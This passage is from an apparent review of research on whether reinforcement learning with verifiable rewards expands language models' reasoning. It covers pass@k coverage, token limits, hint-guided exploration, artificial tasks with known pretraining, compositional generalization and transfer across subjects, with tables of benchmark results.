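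By contrast, coverage rose on BoxNet, a planning puzzle in which the model directs agents on a grid to move colored boxes to matching targets. Nothing like it was in the training data. The mathematics run raised Qwen's pass@1 on BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Dividing pass@1 by pass@1024 gives a rough success rate on the puzzles Qwen solved at least once, which rose from about 11% to about 19%. Gemma's coverage of BoxNet also rose, even though its pass@1 fell.

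The training mix mattered as well. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the two Qwen runs moved coverage in opposite directions. A benchmark's pass@k depends on how many of its problems sit near the edge of what the base model can do, so a study that tests only familiar mathematics will tend to find shrinkage, and one that tests only strange puzzles will tend to find growth. (On artificial tasks, where researchers control what the base model has seen, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports growth that 1,024 attempts from the base model can't match.)

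Coverage doesn't measure how a model solves a problem, so Cheng and colleagues had a language model sort Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by approach, with 16 responses per question before training and 16 after. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to that question. In one programming problem, all 16 base responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's responses used a binary search. However, an approach that the base model uses one time in 50 would be absent from 16 samples 72% of the time. These responses therefore show a large shift in which approaches the model tends to use, but not whether the base model could have written them.

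### Attempts that run out of tokens

All these tests cut a response off after some number of tokens, and a response cut off before its answer counts as a failure. The limit has little effect on a model that answers in a few hundred tokens, but it can largely determine the score of one that reasons at length. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right, so it scores 30%. If training only teaches it to finish 90% of its attempts, and it still gets half of those right, its score rises to 45% with no improvement in its reasoning.

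In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) separates the two effects for 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained from bases that already produced long chains of thought. Each trained model and its base made eight attempts per problem in physics and mathematics. Yang splits the change in pass@1 into three parts that add up exactly:

- **Finishing** is the part that comes from answering before the limit.
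- **Reliability** is the part that comes from being right more often once finished.
- **Reach** is the trained model's score on problems that its base finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the base's score on problems where the trained model did the same.

With limits of roughly 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, whether a model finished its answer accounted for 82% of the change. Much of this was because the base models needed more tokens. On problems where the trained models did better at the 4,000-token limit, they scored 68% and their base models scored 44%, but the base models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. On problems where the trained models did better at the 8,000-token limit, they scored 65%, while their base models scored 38% at that limit and 59% with 64,000 tokens.

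Sixteen of the 20 models came from bases that already finished nearly all their attempts within the limit used in training. Reliability accounted for most of their improvement, adding an average of 3.2 points on physics, which made up very little of the training for most of them. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets and an average of 0.3 on the main physics set. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only five (3.5%) held up as discoveries after resampling or reading.

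Eight failed attempts is a lenient standard for calling a problem out of reach, so it is striking how little met it. However, reach is measured as problems gained minus problems lost, so a model that gained ten hard problems and lost ten others would score zero, even though the ten gains would show that training can add solutions. The same analysis is relevant to *ProRL*. The whole physics gain of a later version, ProRL v2, came from finishing within its 8,000-token training limit.

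### Which problems improve

A benchmark average also hides which problems improve. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) examined the training run of Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero Math, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and grouped the 30 problems of AIME 2025 by the model's success rate before training. The model had failed the hard problems in all 32 attempts. Its average success rate was 3.8% on the medium problems and 22.7% on the easy ones. Most of the improvement came from the easy group. After training, the model still failed most of the hard problems in all 32 attempts. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel line about giving more to those who already have.

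A smaller test supports the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) selected 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterward when it always chose the most likely token. The untrained model solved each of the 29 within 64 random attempts, and on average it had a 60% chance of solving one within four.

If gains go to problems that are already within reach, the base model's success rate might predict which problems will improve. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, tested this with 18 training runs on two base models, most of them released by different groups. Eight runs started from the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model used in *ProRL*, and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Duan sampled each base model up to 256 times per problem and each trained model 64 times, and looked only at problems that the base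 model solved at least once but in less than about 10% of attempts.

Runs from the same base model tended to improve the same problems. Duan split the independent runs into halves, compared the halves' average gains, and estimated that a perfect predictor would correlate at about 0.9 with the average gains across all the runs. Single runs were much noisier, with a typical correlation between two runs from different groups of 0.50 for the first base model and 0.33 for the second. More than half of the variation in a run's gains was specific to that run.

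The average gains of the two base models correlated at only 0.25, so what improves depends on the combination of model and problem, and very little on the problem alone. Labels for topic, number of steps or the need for a key insight explained almost none of the variation in gains. The base model's success rate also predicted gains only weakly, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.29. We would expect this pattern if training brings out abilities that each base model already partly has, though the study's design rules out conclusions about problems that a base model never solves.

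Gains can depend on the training data. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) divided MATH problems by how often Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved them and trained separate copies of the model for 512 steps. The table shows pass@128.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
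| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on easy problems reduced coverage on every test, while training on hard ones roughly preserved it. Nguyen and colleagues describe the last row as an improvement, but the gain on MATH-500 is one problem, and coverage fell on Minerva. The difference between the easy and hard rows is better supported than that improvement.

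They call this tendency primacy bias: a model relies on what it learned first, so it improves mostly where that already works. When they extended the hard-only run to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell, but it kept rising on the problems that the starting model had never solved. Some of that rise would happen without any training, since a model that fails a problem 128 times may solve it in the next 128 attempts. But a run on the full set of problems, measured in the same way, gained less, so resampling doesn't explain all of the rise. The model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve old ones, and the losses outweighed the gains on a benchmark made up mostly of old ones. This would account for a good part of the disagreement between Yue's team and *ProRL*.

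### Guidance toward a first success

The hard problems stay hard largely because GRPO has nothing to learn from when every attempt in a group fails. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 32 attempts on more than half of the problems in DAPO-Math-17K, a popular training set.

The first experiments tested ways to make the model explore more on its own. Ordinary reinforcement learning eventually earned some reward on about 6% of the problems that the model had almost never solved in 128 attempts. A bonus for varied output did no better and made the responses increasingly random, as did loosening GRPO's cap on increases in probability. Rewarding pass@k directly was worse than rewarding single attempts, because that objective also gets no training signal from a group without a success.

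Adding easier problems also worked poorly. When Qu and colleagues mixed 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time, performance on the hard problems improved faster at first but leveled off below where training on them alone had ended. The result was worse still with problems the model solved 60% of the time. Updates kept reinforcing behavior that already earned reward, a problem known as ray interference. In a trial with one hard and one easy problem, choosing a closely related easy problem reduced the effect, but the model still took far longer to learn the hard problem than when it trained on that problem alone.

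Their own method, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), uses human solutions as hints:

1. Select problems that the model almost never solves, even with 32,000 tokens per attempt.
2. Take the opening of a written solution to each, ideally just enough for the model to succeed occasionally.
3. Put that opening in the prompt, with an instruction to build on it.
4. Train by reinforcement learning on a mixture of the prompts with hints and the same problems without them. The model never learns to imitate the hint itself, only its own successful continuations.
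5. Test without hints.

The method depends on the last two steps. Learning to finish a solution from the halfway point helps only if the model can also reach that point by itself. Qu and colleagues argue that backtracking makes this possible, because a model that rechecks and revisits the hint practices the reasoning around it and later reaches similar intermediate states without help.

On the hard training problems, POPE solved 10% more than standard training when each problem got 16 attempts. On two recent competitions, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, the trained model reached up to 58% pass@1 and 83% pass@16, against 48% and 77% for the model it started from. Both measures rose, so the model became more reliable without solving fewer problems, at least over 16 attempts. Because this comparison is with the starting model, the gains include whatever ordinary training would have added. POPE's use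 of hints also places it between reinforcement learning and the distillation that Yue's team found effective.

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *Hard or Just Unreached?*, slightly disturbed models' internal activations while they worked on mathematics problems they had never solved in ordinary sampling, and recovered correct answers to some of them. They caution that the unmodified model wouldn't necessarily reach those answers. Still, the result is another reason not to treat a pass@k of zero as proof that a model has no solution to a problem.

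### Weighting and ordering the problems

Developers who would rather not collect solutions can instead change how much each success counts. In *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), software agents trained with GRPO improved mainly on tasks that they already solved about half the time. Two alternative weightings put more emphasis on successes at harder tasks. A measure of how steeply pass@k rises with more attempts fell from 0.39 to 0.34 under GRPO, but was 0.39 and 0.37 under the alternatives. GRPO still gave the largest overall lift, while the alternatives kept more of the benefit of extra attempts. The alternatives can't replace hints on problems that the model never solves, because there are no successes to weight.

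In curriculum training, a developer measures how often the model solves each problem, starts with those it solves fairly often, and moves on to harder ones as it improves. The model could then learn from the harder problems if practice on the easier ones raised its success rate enough for most groups of attempts to contain a success. It is uncertain whether practice helps this much. The mixing experiments in *POPE* are discouraging, but they used easy and hard problems together, and a curriculum that drops the easy ones in time might avoid the interference between them.

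Duan's results suggest that the usual way of ordering problems, by the base model's own success rate, is also crude, because that rate poorly predicts which rarely solved problems will improve. The success rate of a larger model from the same family was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.45 with the average gains. For a single new run, the best predictor was the gains of another model trained from the same base, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the other signals combined. A developer who has already trained one model could use its gains to choose problems for the next, but those gains aren't available the first time a base model goes through reinforcement learning.

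## Experiments on artificial tasks with known pretraining

Sampling can't show whether a trained model's approach is new or was just rare in the base model, and outsiders don't know what text Qwen or Llama was trained on. Some researchers therefore build small artificial tasks for which they write every pretraining example and a program can check every step the model takes. If no example contained a certain kind of step, the model can't have learned it by imitation.

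### A world of rewriting rules

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, uses an artificial task with 20 letters and a set of rules that expand a letter into a short string. Each string belongs to only one letter, so the rules also work in reverse, contracting a string to its letter. If *ae* contracts to *c* and *bc* contracts to *a*, a model can shrink *bae* to *bc* and then to *a*. It could also go from *bae* to *a* in one step, a valid shortcut that is not itself a rule. The researchers call this a macro contraction. A parallel contraction applies two separate rules at once, for example turning *dffae* into *bc* when *dff* contracts to *b* and *ae* to *c*.

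They pretrained a small model from scratch on random chains of single-rule steps, so it never saw either kind of shortcut. For reinforcement learning, they expanded one letter into a long word, and the model had to shrink the word back to that letter within 256 tokens. The reward was 1 if each step started from the previous step's result and the last step gave the right letter, and 0 otherwise. It did not depend on whether the steps obeyed the rules, so the model could also earn it with an invalid jump.

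The test problems came in five groups of 16. In the easiest group, a solution using one rule at a time fits within 256 tokens. Each harder group needs one more step than the last, so a model can finish within the limit only by taking shortcuts. In 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 problems in the easiest group, three in the second, one in the third and none in the two hardest. After GRPO training on only the three easier groups, the model solved problems from the two hardest groups within 16 attempts.

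The base model failed all 32,768 attempts on the two hardest groups, so its average success rate there is below about 0.01%. But it failed largely because of the token limit. With more tokens, it might have solved some of these problems one rule at a time, much as Yang's base models improved when they had more tokens. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce a shorter procedure that no example demonstrated, but weaker evidence that training can produce answers the base model couldn't reach with a longer procedure.

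### How shortcuts spread

At first, training mainly made the model better at using single rules. Macro contractions started to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions became common later. By the end, the model had already used most of the macros in its solutions at earlier checkpoints.

Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems improved results faster at first and then stalled. It produced many shortcuts too, but a large share of them were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues trace the difference to failed attempts, which GRPO uses and rejection fine-tuning throws away. Suppose $n$ of $G$ attempts succeed, and a certain rewrite appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Ignoring the cap and the KL penalty, GRPO's total push on that rewrite is proportional to

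$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right).$$

If two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid rewrite appears in one of the two successes and both failures, the bracket is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, so GRPO makes the rewrite less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model only on the successes, so the model learns to imitate the invalid rewrite along with the useful steps.

With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would initially push the model in the same direction, which may be why rejection fine-tuning starts well. Its problems come from repeatedly copying a limited set of successful attempts, including their mistakes.

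The researchers also varied the weight on contractions in pretraining. When a word allows three expansions and one contraction, the contraction has a 25% chance of coming next if the weights are equal, and a 57% chance at the standard weight of 4. A higher weight makes contractions, and runs of consecutive contractions, more common. Models pretrained with a low weight never reliably learned shortcuts during reinforcement learning.

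A control run separated the two effects by including about as many contractions as a run with a weight of 2, but fewer of them in a row. The model behaved like one pretrained with a weight of 1. A model apparently needs plenty of earlier practice at taking contractions one after another to learn the jump from *bae* to *a*.

### The same test in Qwen3-4B

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and Boolean circuits, which are lists of gates that compute true or false values. The expression B XOR B is always false, so A XOR (B XOR B) simplifies to A. A model can remove the two gates one at a time or both at once. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen to remove single gates, with meaningless tokens in place of names like XOR. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers within 128 tokens.

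The four groups of circuits that required shortcuts had 40 circuits each. Within 16 attempts per circuit, the trained model solved 27 circuits in the easiest group and 20, 6 and 4 in the successively harder groups. The fine-tuned starting model rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. An exact check found no invalid steps in the trained model's successful solutions.

| Shortcut | Needed during training? | Correct uses on test circuits |
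|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed from circuit to circuit, so the model had learned operations rather than fixed strings. It also extended them to a similar case that training had never required. But it never used absorption, the shortcut in the last row, which doesn't rely on removing a part with a constant value.

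This makes it less likely that the grammar result is specific to tiny models, but it gives up the grammar's main advantage, known pretraining. Qwen's pretraining data is unknown and almost certainly included Boolean algebra. Fine-tuning on single-gate steps may also have made shortcuts rarer than in the original Qwen, which would make the starting model look weaker.

### Composing known functions

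Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, asked whether a model that knows two functions can learn to apply one to the result of the other. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing repeated characters, and gave them uninformative names such as "func_16". They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that showed only the functions' names. They tested it on functions left out of the reinforcement learning stage. Level 2 problems nest two functions, Level 3 problems nest three, and so on.

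| Second stage of training | Level 2 accuracy | Level 3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| GRPO on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Training on pairs also raised Level 4 accuracy from about 1% to 15%, so the model had learned something that extended to longer chains.

The model from the single-function run got about 90% of single functions right, so it should have solved about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples if it had applied one function after another. Most of its Level 3 failures came from ignoring or misreading the nesting. After GRPO on pairs, the model no longer ignored the nesting, and its most common error was getting a single function wrong.

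More reliable steps are therefore not always enough, which seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' argument that better steps produce new abilities. They trained models only on single operations, yet success on chains of two to five operations correlated with the product of the step success rates, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. Their models may already have been able to work through a long expression, while Yuan's Llama had just been fine-tuned on one function at a time and may have learned to apply only one. If so, GRPO partly restored a behavior that fine-tuning had suppressed in Yuan's experiment. Abdulsalam and colleagues raise a related objection, that a large pretrained model may already have had patterns of composition that training could amplify.

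Yuan and colleagues also measured pass@k. On Levels 1 and 2, the starting model caught up with the trained model as attempts increased, as base models do on ordinary benchmarks. On Level 5, the trained model's lead grew from about 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Averaging results over easy and hard problems could hide a gain like this.

The skill partly carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Training on string compositions raised accuracy with three numbers from about 17% to 35%, but only if the model had already learned the basics of Countdown. With four numbers, accuracy reached about 6%.

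### How much exposure, and how hard the problems

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied both the pretraining and the difficulty of the problems used after it. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, set in places such as zoos and schools. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it needed, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

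In the difficulty experiments, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. With 128 attempts, the base model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost none with 15 to 20. GRPO on any range of problems only sharpened the model within the pretraining range, raising pass@1 there but leaving pass@128 unchanged. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on both harder ranges, and the largest gain in these experiments was 42 points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were well within the model's range or far beyond it.

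Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the "edge of competence". They recommend a curriculum that stays within this range as the model improves. Their result fits the pattern on ordinary benchmarks, where coverage grew mostly on unfamiliar tasks.

One experiment varied how much of a particular setting models saw during pretraining. The models were pretrained on problems of every length in one setting but only on two-operation problems in a second, then trained with GRPO on problems of every length in both. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skills to it. At 1%, they could solve problems there with as many as 20 operations, so a small amount of practice with basic problems was enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

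Zhang and colleagues' results don't establish 1% as a general threshold. They tested nothing between 0.1% and 1%, and 1% of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million tokens. Large models train on trillions of tokens, so if the amount matters rather than the share, a far smaller share would provide as much practice.

They also compared GRPO with mid-training, here meaning further next-token prediction on problems with 11 to 14 operations. For a fixed amount of compute, spending 20% on GRPO and the rest on mid-training gave the best pass@1 on problems of that length, but spending 80% on GRPO worked better on the longer problems. It seems that training on examples teaches skills near the model's current range with less compute, while reinforcement learning does more to extend that range.

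### Three kinds of generalization in mathematics

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, got more discouraging results. They generated mathematics problems from 40 templates and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems per experiment. They controlled the training problems but not Qwen's pretraining. Each experiment tested one of three kinds of generalization:

- **Exploratory generalization** applies a known method to a harder case. A model might practice counting rectangles in an octagon, then count them in a 12-sided figure.
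- **Compositional generalization** combines skills that the model practiced separately. After finding common factors of integers and roots of polynomials, it might have to find a common factor of two polynomials.
- **Transformative generalization** requires a different method. A model might practice finding roots by testing likely fractions, then face $x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x = 4$. No fraction works, but substituting $x = t - 2/t$ turns the equation into $t^5 - 32/t^5 = 4$, which is a quadratic in $t^5$.

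Exploratory generalization improved most, though unevenly. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the trained difficulty and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. But on greatest-common-divisor problems, accuracy at the fifth level of difficulty stayed at 3% after training on the first four.

The model got much better at many of the separate skills, gaining nearly 70 points on problems about rotating polygons, but its accuracy on problems that combined skills usually rose by 6 points or less. It did not improve on problems that combined common divisors with polynomial roots.

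On transformative problems, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. The one notable gain, of 10 points, came from variants that the old method could still solve. Training raised accuracy on the familiar version of a matrix problem by 56 points but lowered it by 30 points, from 70%, on the transformative version, where the model increasingly used the old method even though it no longer worked.

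### When composition is learned

Yuan and colleagues answer that OMEGA never rewarded the model for combining skills. Their own single-function run failed for the same reason, so the two studies' results are more consistent than their conclusions. But their explanation doesn't address the transformative results, and other experiments show that rewarding combinations is not always enough.

*Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five algebra problems. Reinforcement learning helped a lot if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, but not at all if it had included only single problems. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found something similar with chains of four string functions. Direct reinforcement learning never reached 3% accuracy. Supervised training on compositions brought the model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it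 to about 50%.

A lack of early successes could explain both failures. Yuan's starting model already solved some pairs, so GRPO had some successes to reinforce. A model that starts with chains of three or more may almost never succeed.

This doesn't explain the results of Ma and Anand (2026), *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. Their models, with up to 32 billion parameters, wrote programs that transform grids of numbers. Even after the models were fine-tuned on two-step programs, reinforcement learning added only 2.1 points at 64 attempts and nothing detectable at 256 or more. Success on three-step and four-step programs stayed flat. The fine-tuning examples also had to require two steps to teach composition. Examples that could be learned as a single operation taught almost none, such as flipping a grid both horizontally and vertically, which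 is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees.

A difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Yuan's prompts state which functions to apply and in what order, so the model only has to carry out the plan. In Ma and Anand's task, the model sees example inputs and outputs and must find the plan itself. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Qin and colleagues found a similar split in mathematics in 2025, where reinforcement learning mostly improved the execution of known solutions and weak planning limited progress on less familiar problems.

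The division isn't absolute. Countdown requires a search for the right expression, and Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on it could handle expressions with more numbers or new structures. The models learned balanced expressions such as $(8-2)\times(5+1)$ before deeply nested ones, and continued to struggle when the nesting was on the right, as in $8-(6\div(5-2))$.

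### What carries over to larger models

The most useful lesson for larger models is that they learn more from training on combined problems than on separate skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) tested this with models of 4 to 30 billion parameters by joining pairs of existing problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. The table shows average accuracy on chains of three problems.

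| Model size | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The models trained on pairs also improved on standard tests, so they had learned more than how to handle an unfamiliar format. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on combined tasks improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills did not reliably help with combined tasks.

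These results don't show whether a larger model gained the kind of new ability that the grammar experiment could test for. All four models in *Composition-RL* could already solve many three-problem chains after ordinary training, and each chain stated the order of its problems, so the models didn't have to find a plan.

The negative results are also hard to extend to larger models. OMEGA's failures on transformative problems came from briefly training a 7-billion-parameter model on narrow sets of problems, where the old method always earned the reward. A larger model trained on many subjects will have been exposed to more methods and may rely less on any one of them. Its pretraining will also have covered so much text that a method that looks new may be one it learned then.

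## Trials of transfer from one subject to another

Artificial tasks can show whether a model learns to combine skills, but not whether practice in mathematics helps with chemistry or programming. Transfer from mathematics matters to developers because mathematics problems are plentiful and easy to check, while many useful tasks are neither. Several teams have trained models on one subject with RLVR and tested them on others. Mathematics scores rose after training on almost any subject, while logic and puzzle scores rose mainly after training on logic and puzzles. Some of the apparent transfer probably comes from better formatting of answers. Some models also became worse at following instructions.

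### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began with a survey of more than 20 released reasoning models. They sorted tests into mathematics, other reasoning, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. For each group they averaged the model's relative gains over its starting model, written $\Delta R$, and defined a transferability index:

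$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{group}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{group}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}.$$

If mathematics scores rise by 50% of their starting value and other reasoning scores by 10%, the index for other reasoning is 20. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the index was negative for all nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning and positive for five of the six trained by reinforcement learning.

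The survey can't show that the training method caused this difference. Seven of the nine fine-tuned models started from versions that already followed instructions, so they had more existing ability that training could erode, while all six reinforcement learning models started from base models. The index is also unstable when the gain in mathematics is small, which is why one fine-tuned model scored 741.5 on other reasoning.

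Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison using Qwen3-14B-Base and 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy of the model to imitate correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. They trained another with 140 steps of GRPO, with rewards based only on whether its answers were correct.

| Test | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
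| GPQA Diamond | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning gave similar results in mathematics and science, but only reinforcement learning improved programming and preserved instruction-following. On the four tests of other reasoning, the base model averaged 30.2%, compared with 45.3% after fine-tuning and 51.0% after reinforcement learning. (The paper gives the last figure as 60.0%, which doesn't match its four scores.) The fine-tuning run also used a learning rate 50 times as high, so the trial compares two whole training setups rather than two kinds of feedback.

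*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured five separate skills, including calculation, recalling facts and spotting errors, in Qwen3 models trained the same way. Reinforcement learning kept the skills in balance, while fine-tuning strengthened a few and pushed others below the base model's level. Neither method transferred well to tasks that need little reasoning.

### Training on each subject in turn

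Other trials varied the training subject. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025; not the Cheng team that modeled reasoning strategies) collected checkable problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) and table reading. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 problems from each subject.

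Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training problems came from another subject. They improved little at logic, simulation and table problems unless they were trained on those subjects. Within mathematics and programming, training on other subjects readily raised scores on easy tests such as MATH-500 and HumanEval, but raised them much less on harder ones such as AIME and LiveCodeBench.

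Released models show the same gap between mathematics and logic. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024 but 0.5% on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model of the same size on all six subjects, and it scored 34.9% on AIME 2024 and 45.2% on Zebra puzzles.

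In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial with Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained it for 15 passes through 5,000 problems in mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The logic problems all involved some speakers who always tell the truth and others who always lie. The puzzles covered 36 types.

### The same data in two models

Transfer depends on the starting model as well as the subject. In the 200-step runs described earlier, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics problems assembled by Huan and colleagues. On 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four. Their scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14, though a few of those changes were under a point. In planning, for example, Qwen gained 11.8 points and Gemma lost 4.3.

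Gemma had learned much less from the training, which may be part of the reason. Its MATH-500 score rose by only 2.0 points, against 11.9 for Qwen. It had also been tuned to follow instructions before the experiment.

The table gives the results of the four trials as changes in percentage points, except in the last row, which describes the six-subject trial in words. Huan and colleagues ran the 140-step trial, Cheng and colleagues the two 200-step runs, and Yang and colleagues the Qwen3-4B-Base runs. The tests in these rows are MATH-500, GPQA, LiveCodeBench and, for planning, ACPBench.

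| Training subject | Starting model | Mathematics | Science | Programming | Planning or logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-14B-Base, 140 steps | +27.4 | +15.1 | +10.9 | +54.7 (planning) | – |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-14B-Base, 200 steps | +11.9 | +4.9 | +5.9 | +11.8 (planning) | – |
| Mathematics | Gemma-3-12B-IT, 200 steps | +2.0 | −2.2 | +0.3 | −4.3 (planning) | – |
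| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Base | +25.7 | +9.0 | – | +9.0 (logic) | +3.8 |
| Science | Qwen3-4B-Base | +20.8 | +27.3 | – | +3.6 (logic) | +2.3 |
| Logic | Qwen3-4B-Base | +24.2 | +13.4 | – | +76.6 (logic) | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | Qwen3-4B-Base | +18.2 | +18.5 | – | +12.8 (logic) | +26.7 |
| Any of the other five subjects | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | Gain, mostly on easier tests | Gain | Gain, mostly on easier tests | Little or none (logic) | – |

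For Qwen3-4B-Base, logic training raised mathematics scores almost as much as mathematics training did. But mathematics training raised logic scores by only 9 points, compared with 77 from logic training.

### Order and mixing

Training a model on two subjects in sequence can undo some of what it learned from the first. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then science, it scored 83.3% on MATH-500 and 40.8% on GPQA, slightly better than training on either subject alone. The reverse order gave 77.8% on MATH-500 and only 25.4% on GPQA, about what guessing would give.

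The pattern held when the researchers added a third subject. Across all 12 training orders they tried, GPQA scores were between 35.9% and 39.4% when science came after mathematics, and between 26.3% and 32.4% when it came before. Later mathematics training may have made the model less likely to answer with a letter, because all the science problems were multiple-choice and mathematics problems usually aren't. The researchers did not test this explanation.

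That explanation is incomplete, because early training can also interfere with later learning. The model scored only 63.8% in logic after training on science, then mathematics, then logic, compared with 88.1% after training on logic alone.

Mixing the subjects avoided most of these problems. Training on mathematics, science and logic in a single run gave an average score of 71.9%, while training on them in sequence gave averages from 56.3% to 70.0%. Only mathematics did better in a sequence, reaching up to 84.0% compared with 80.4% in the mixed run. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of their six subjects matched or beat training on the tested subject alone. But their mixed run had six times as many problems, so the result shows that the subjects interfere little with each other, not that mixing is better for a fixed amount of data.

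### What mathematics training can cost

IFEval measures instruction-following with requests that a program can check, such as putting an email's title in double angle brackets. Huan and colleagues found no drop in IFEval scores after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Cheng and colleagues found a drop of 6.6 points with the same base model, the same source of problems and very similar settings. Their run was 60 steps longer, but nobody has tested whether that explains the difference.

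The next table gives the changes on IFEval and four other tests, in percentage points. In HaluEval, the model judges whether a given answer contains invented information, and in ToolUse it must correctly write a request to an outside program. WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest measure whether a model refuses requests when it should.

| Test | Qwen, RL (Huan's run) | Qwen, RL (Cheng's run) | Gemma, RL | Qwen, fine-tuning (Cheng's run) | Gemma, fine-tuning |
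|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 | −44.2 | −45.4 |
| HaluEval | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 | −35.8 | −61.2 |
| ToolUse | – | −8.2 | +9.3 | −26.8 | −34.0 |
| WildJailbreak | – | −8.4 | −1.7 | −25.5 | −21.1 |
| WildGuardTest | – | −7.7 | −1.2 | −49.5 | −28.2 |

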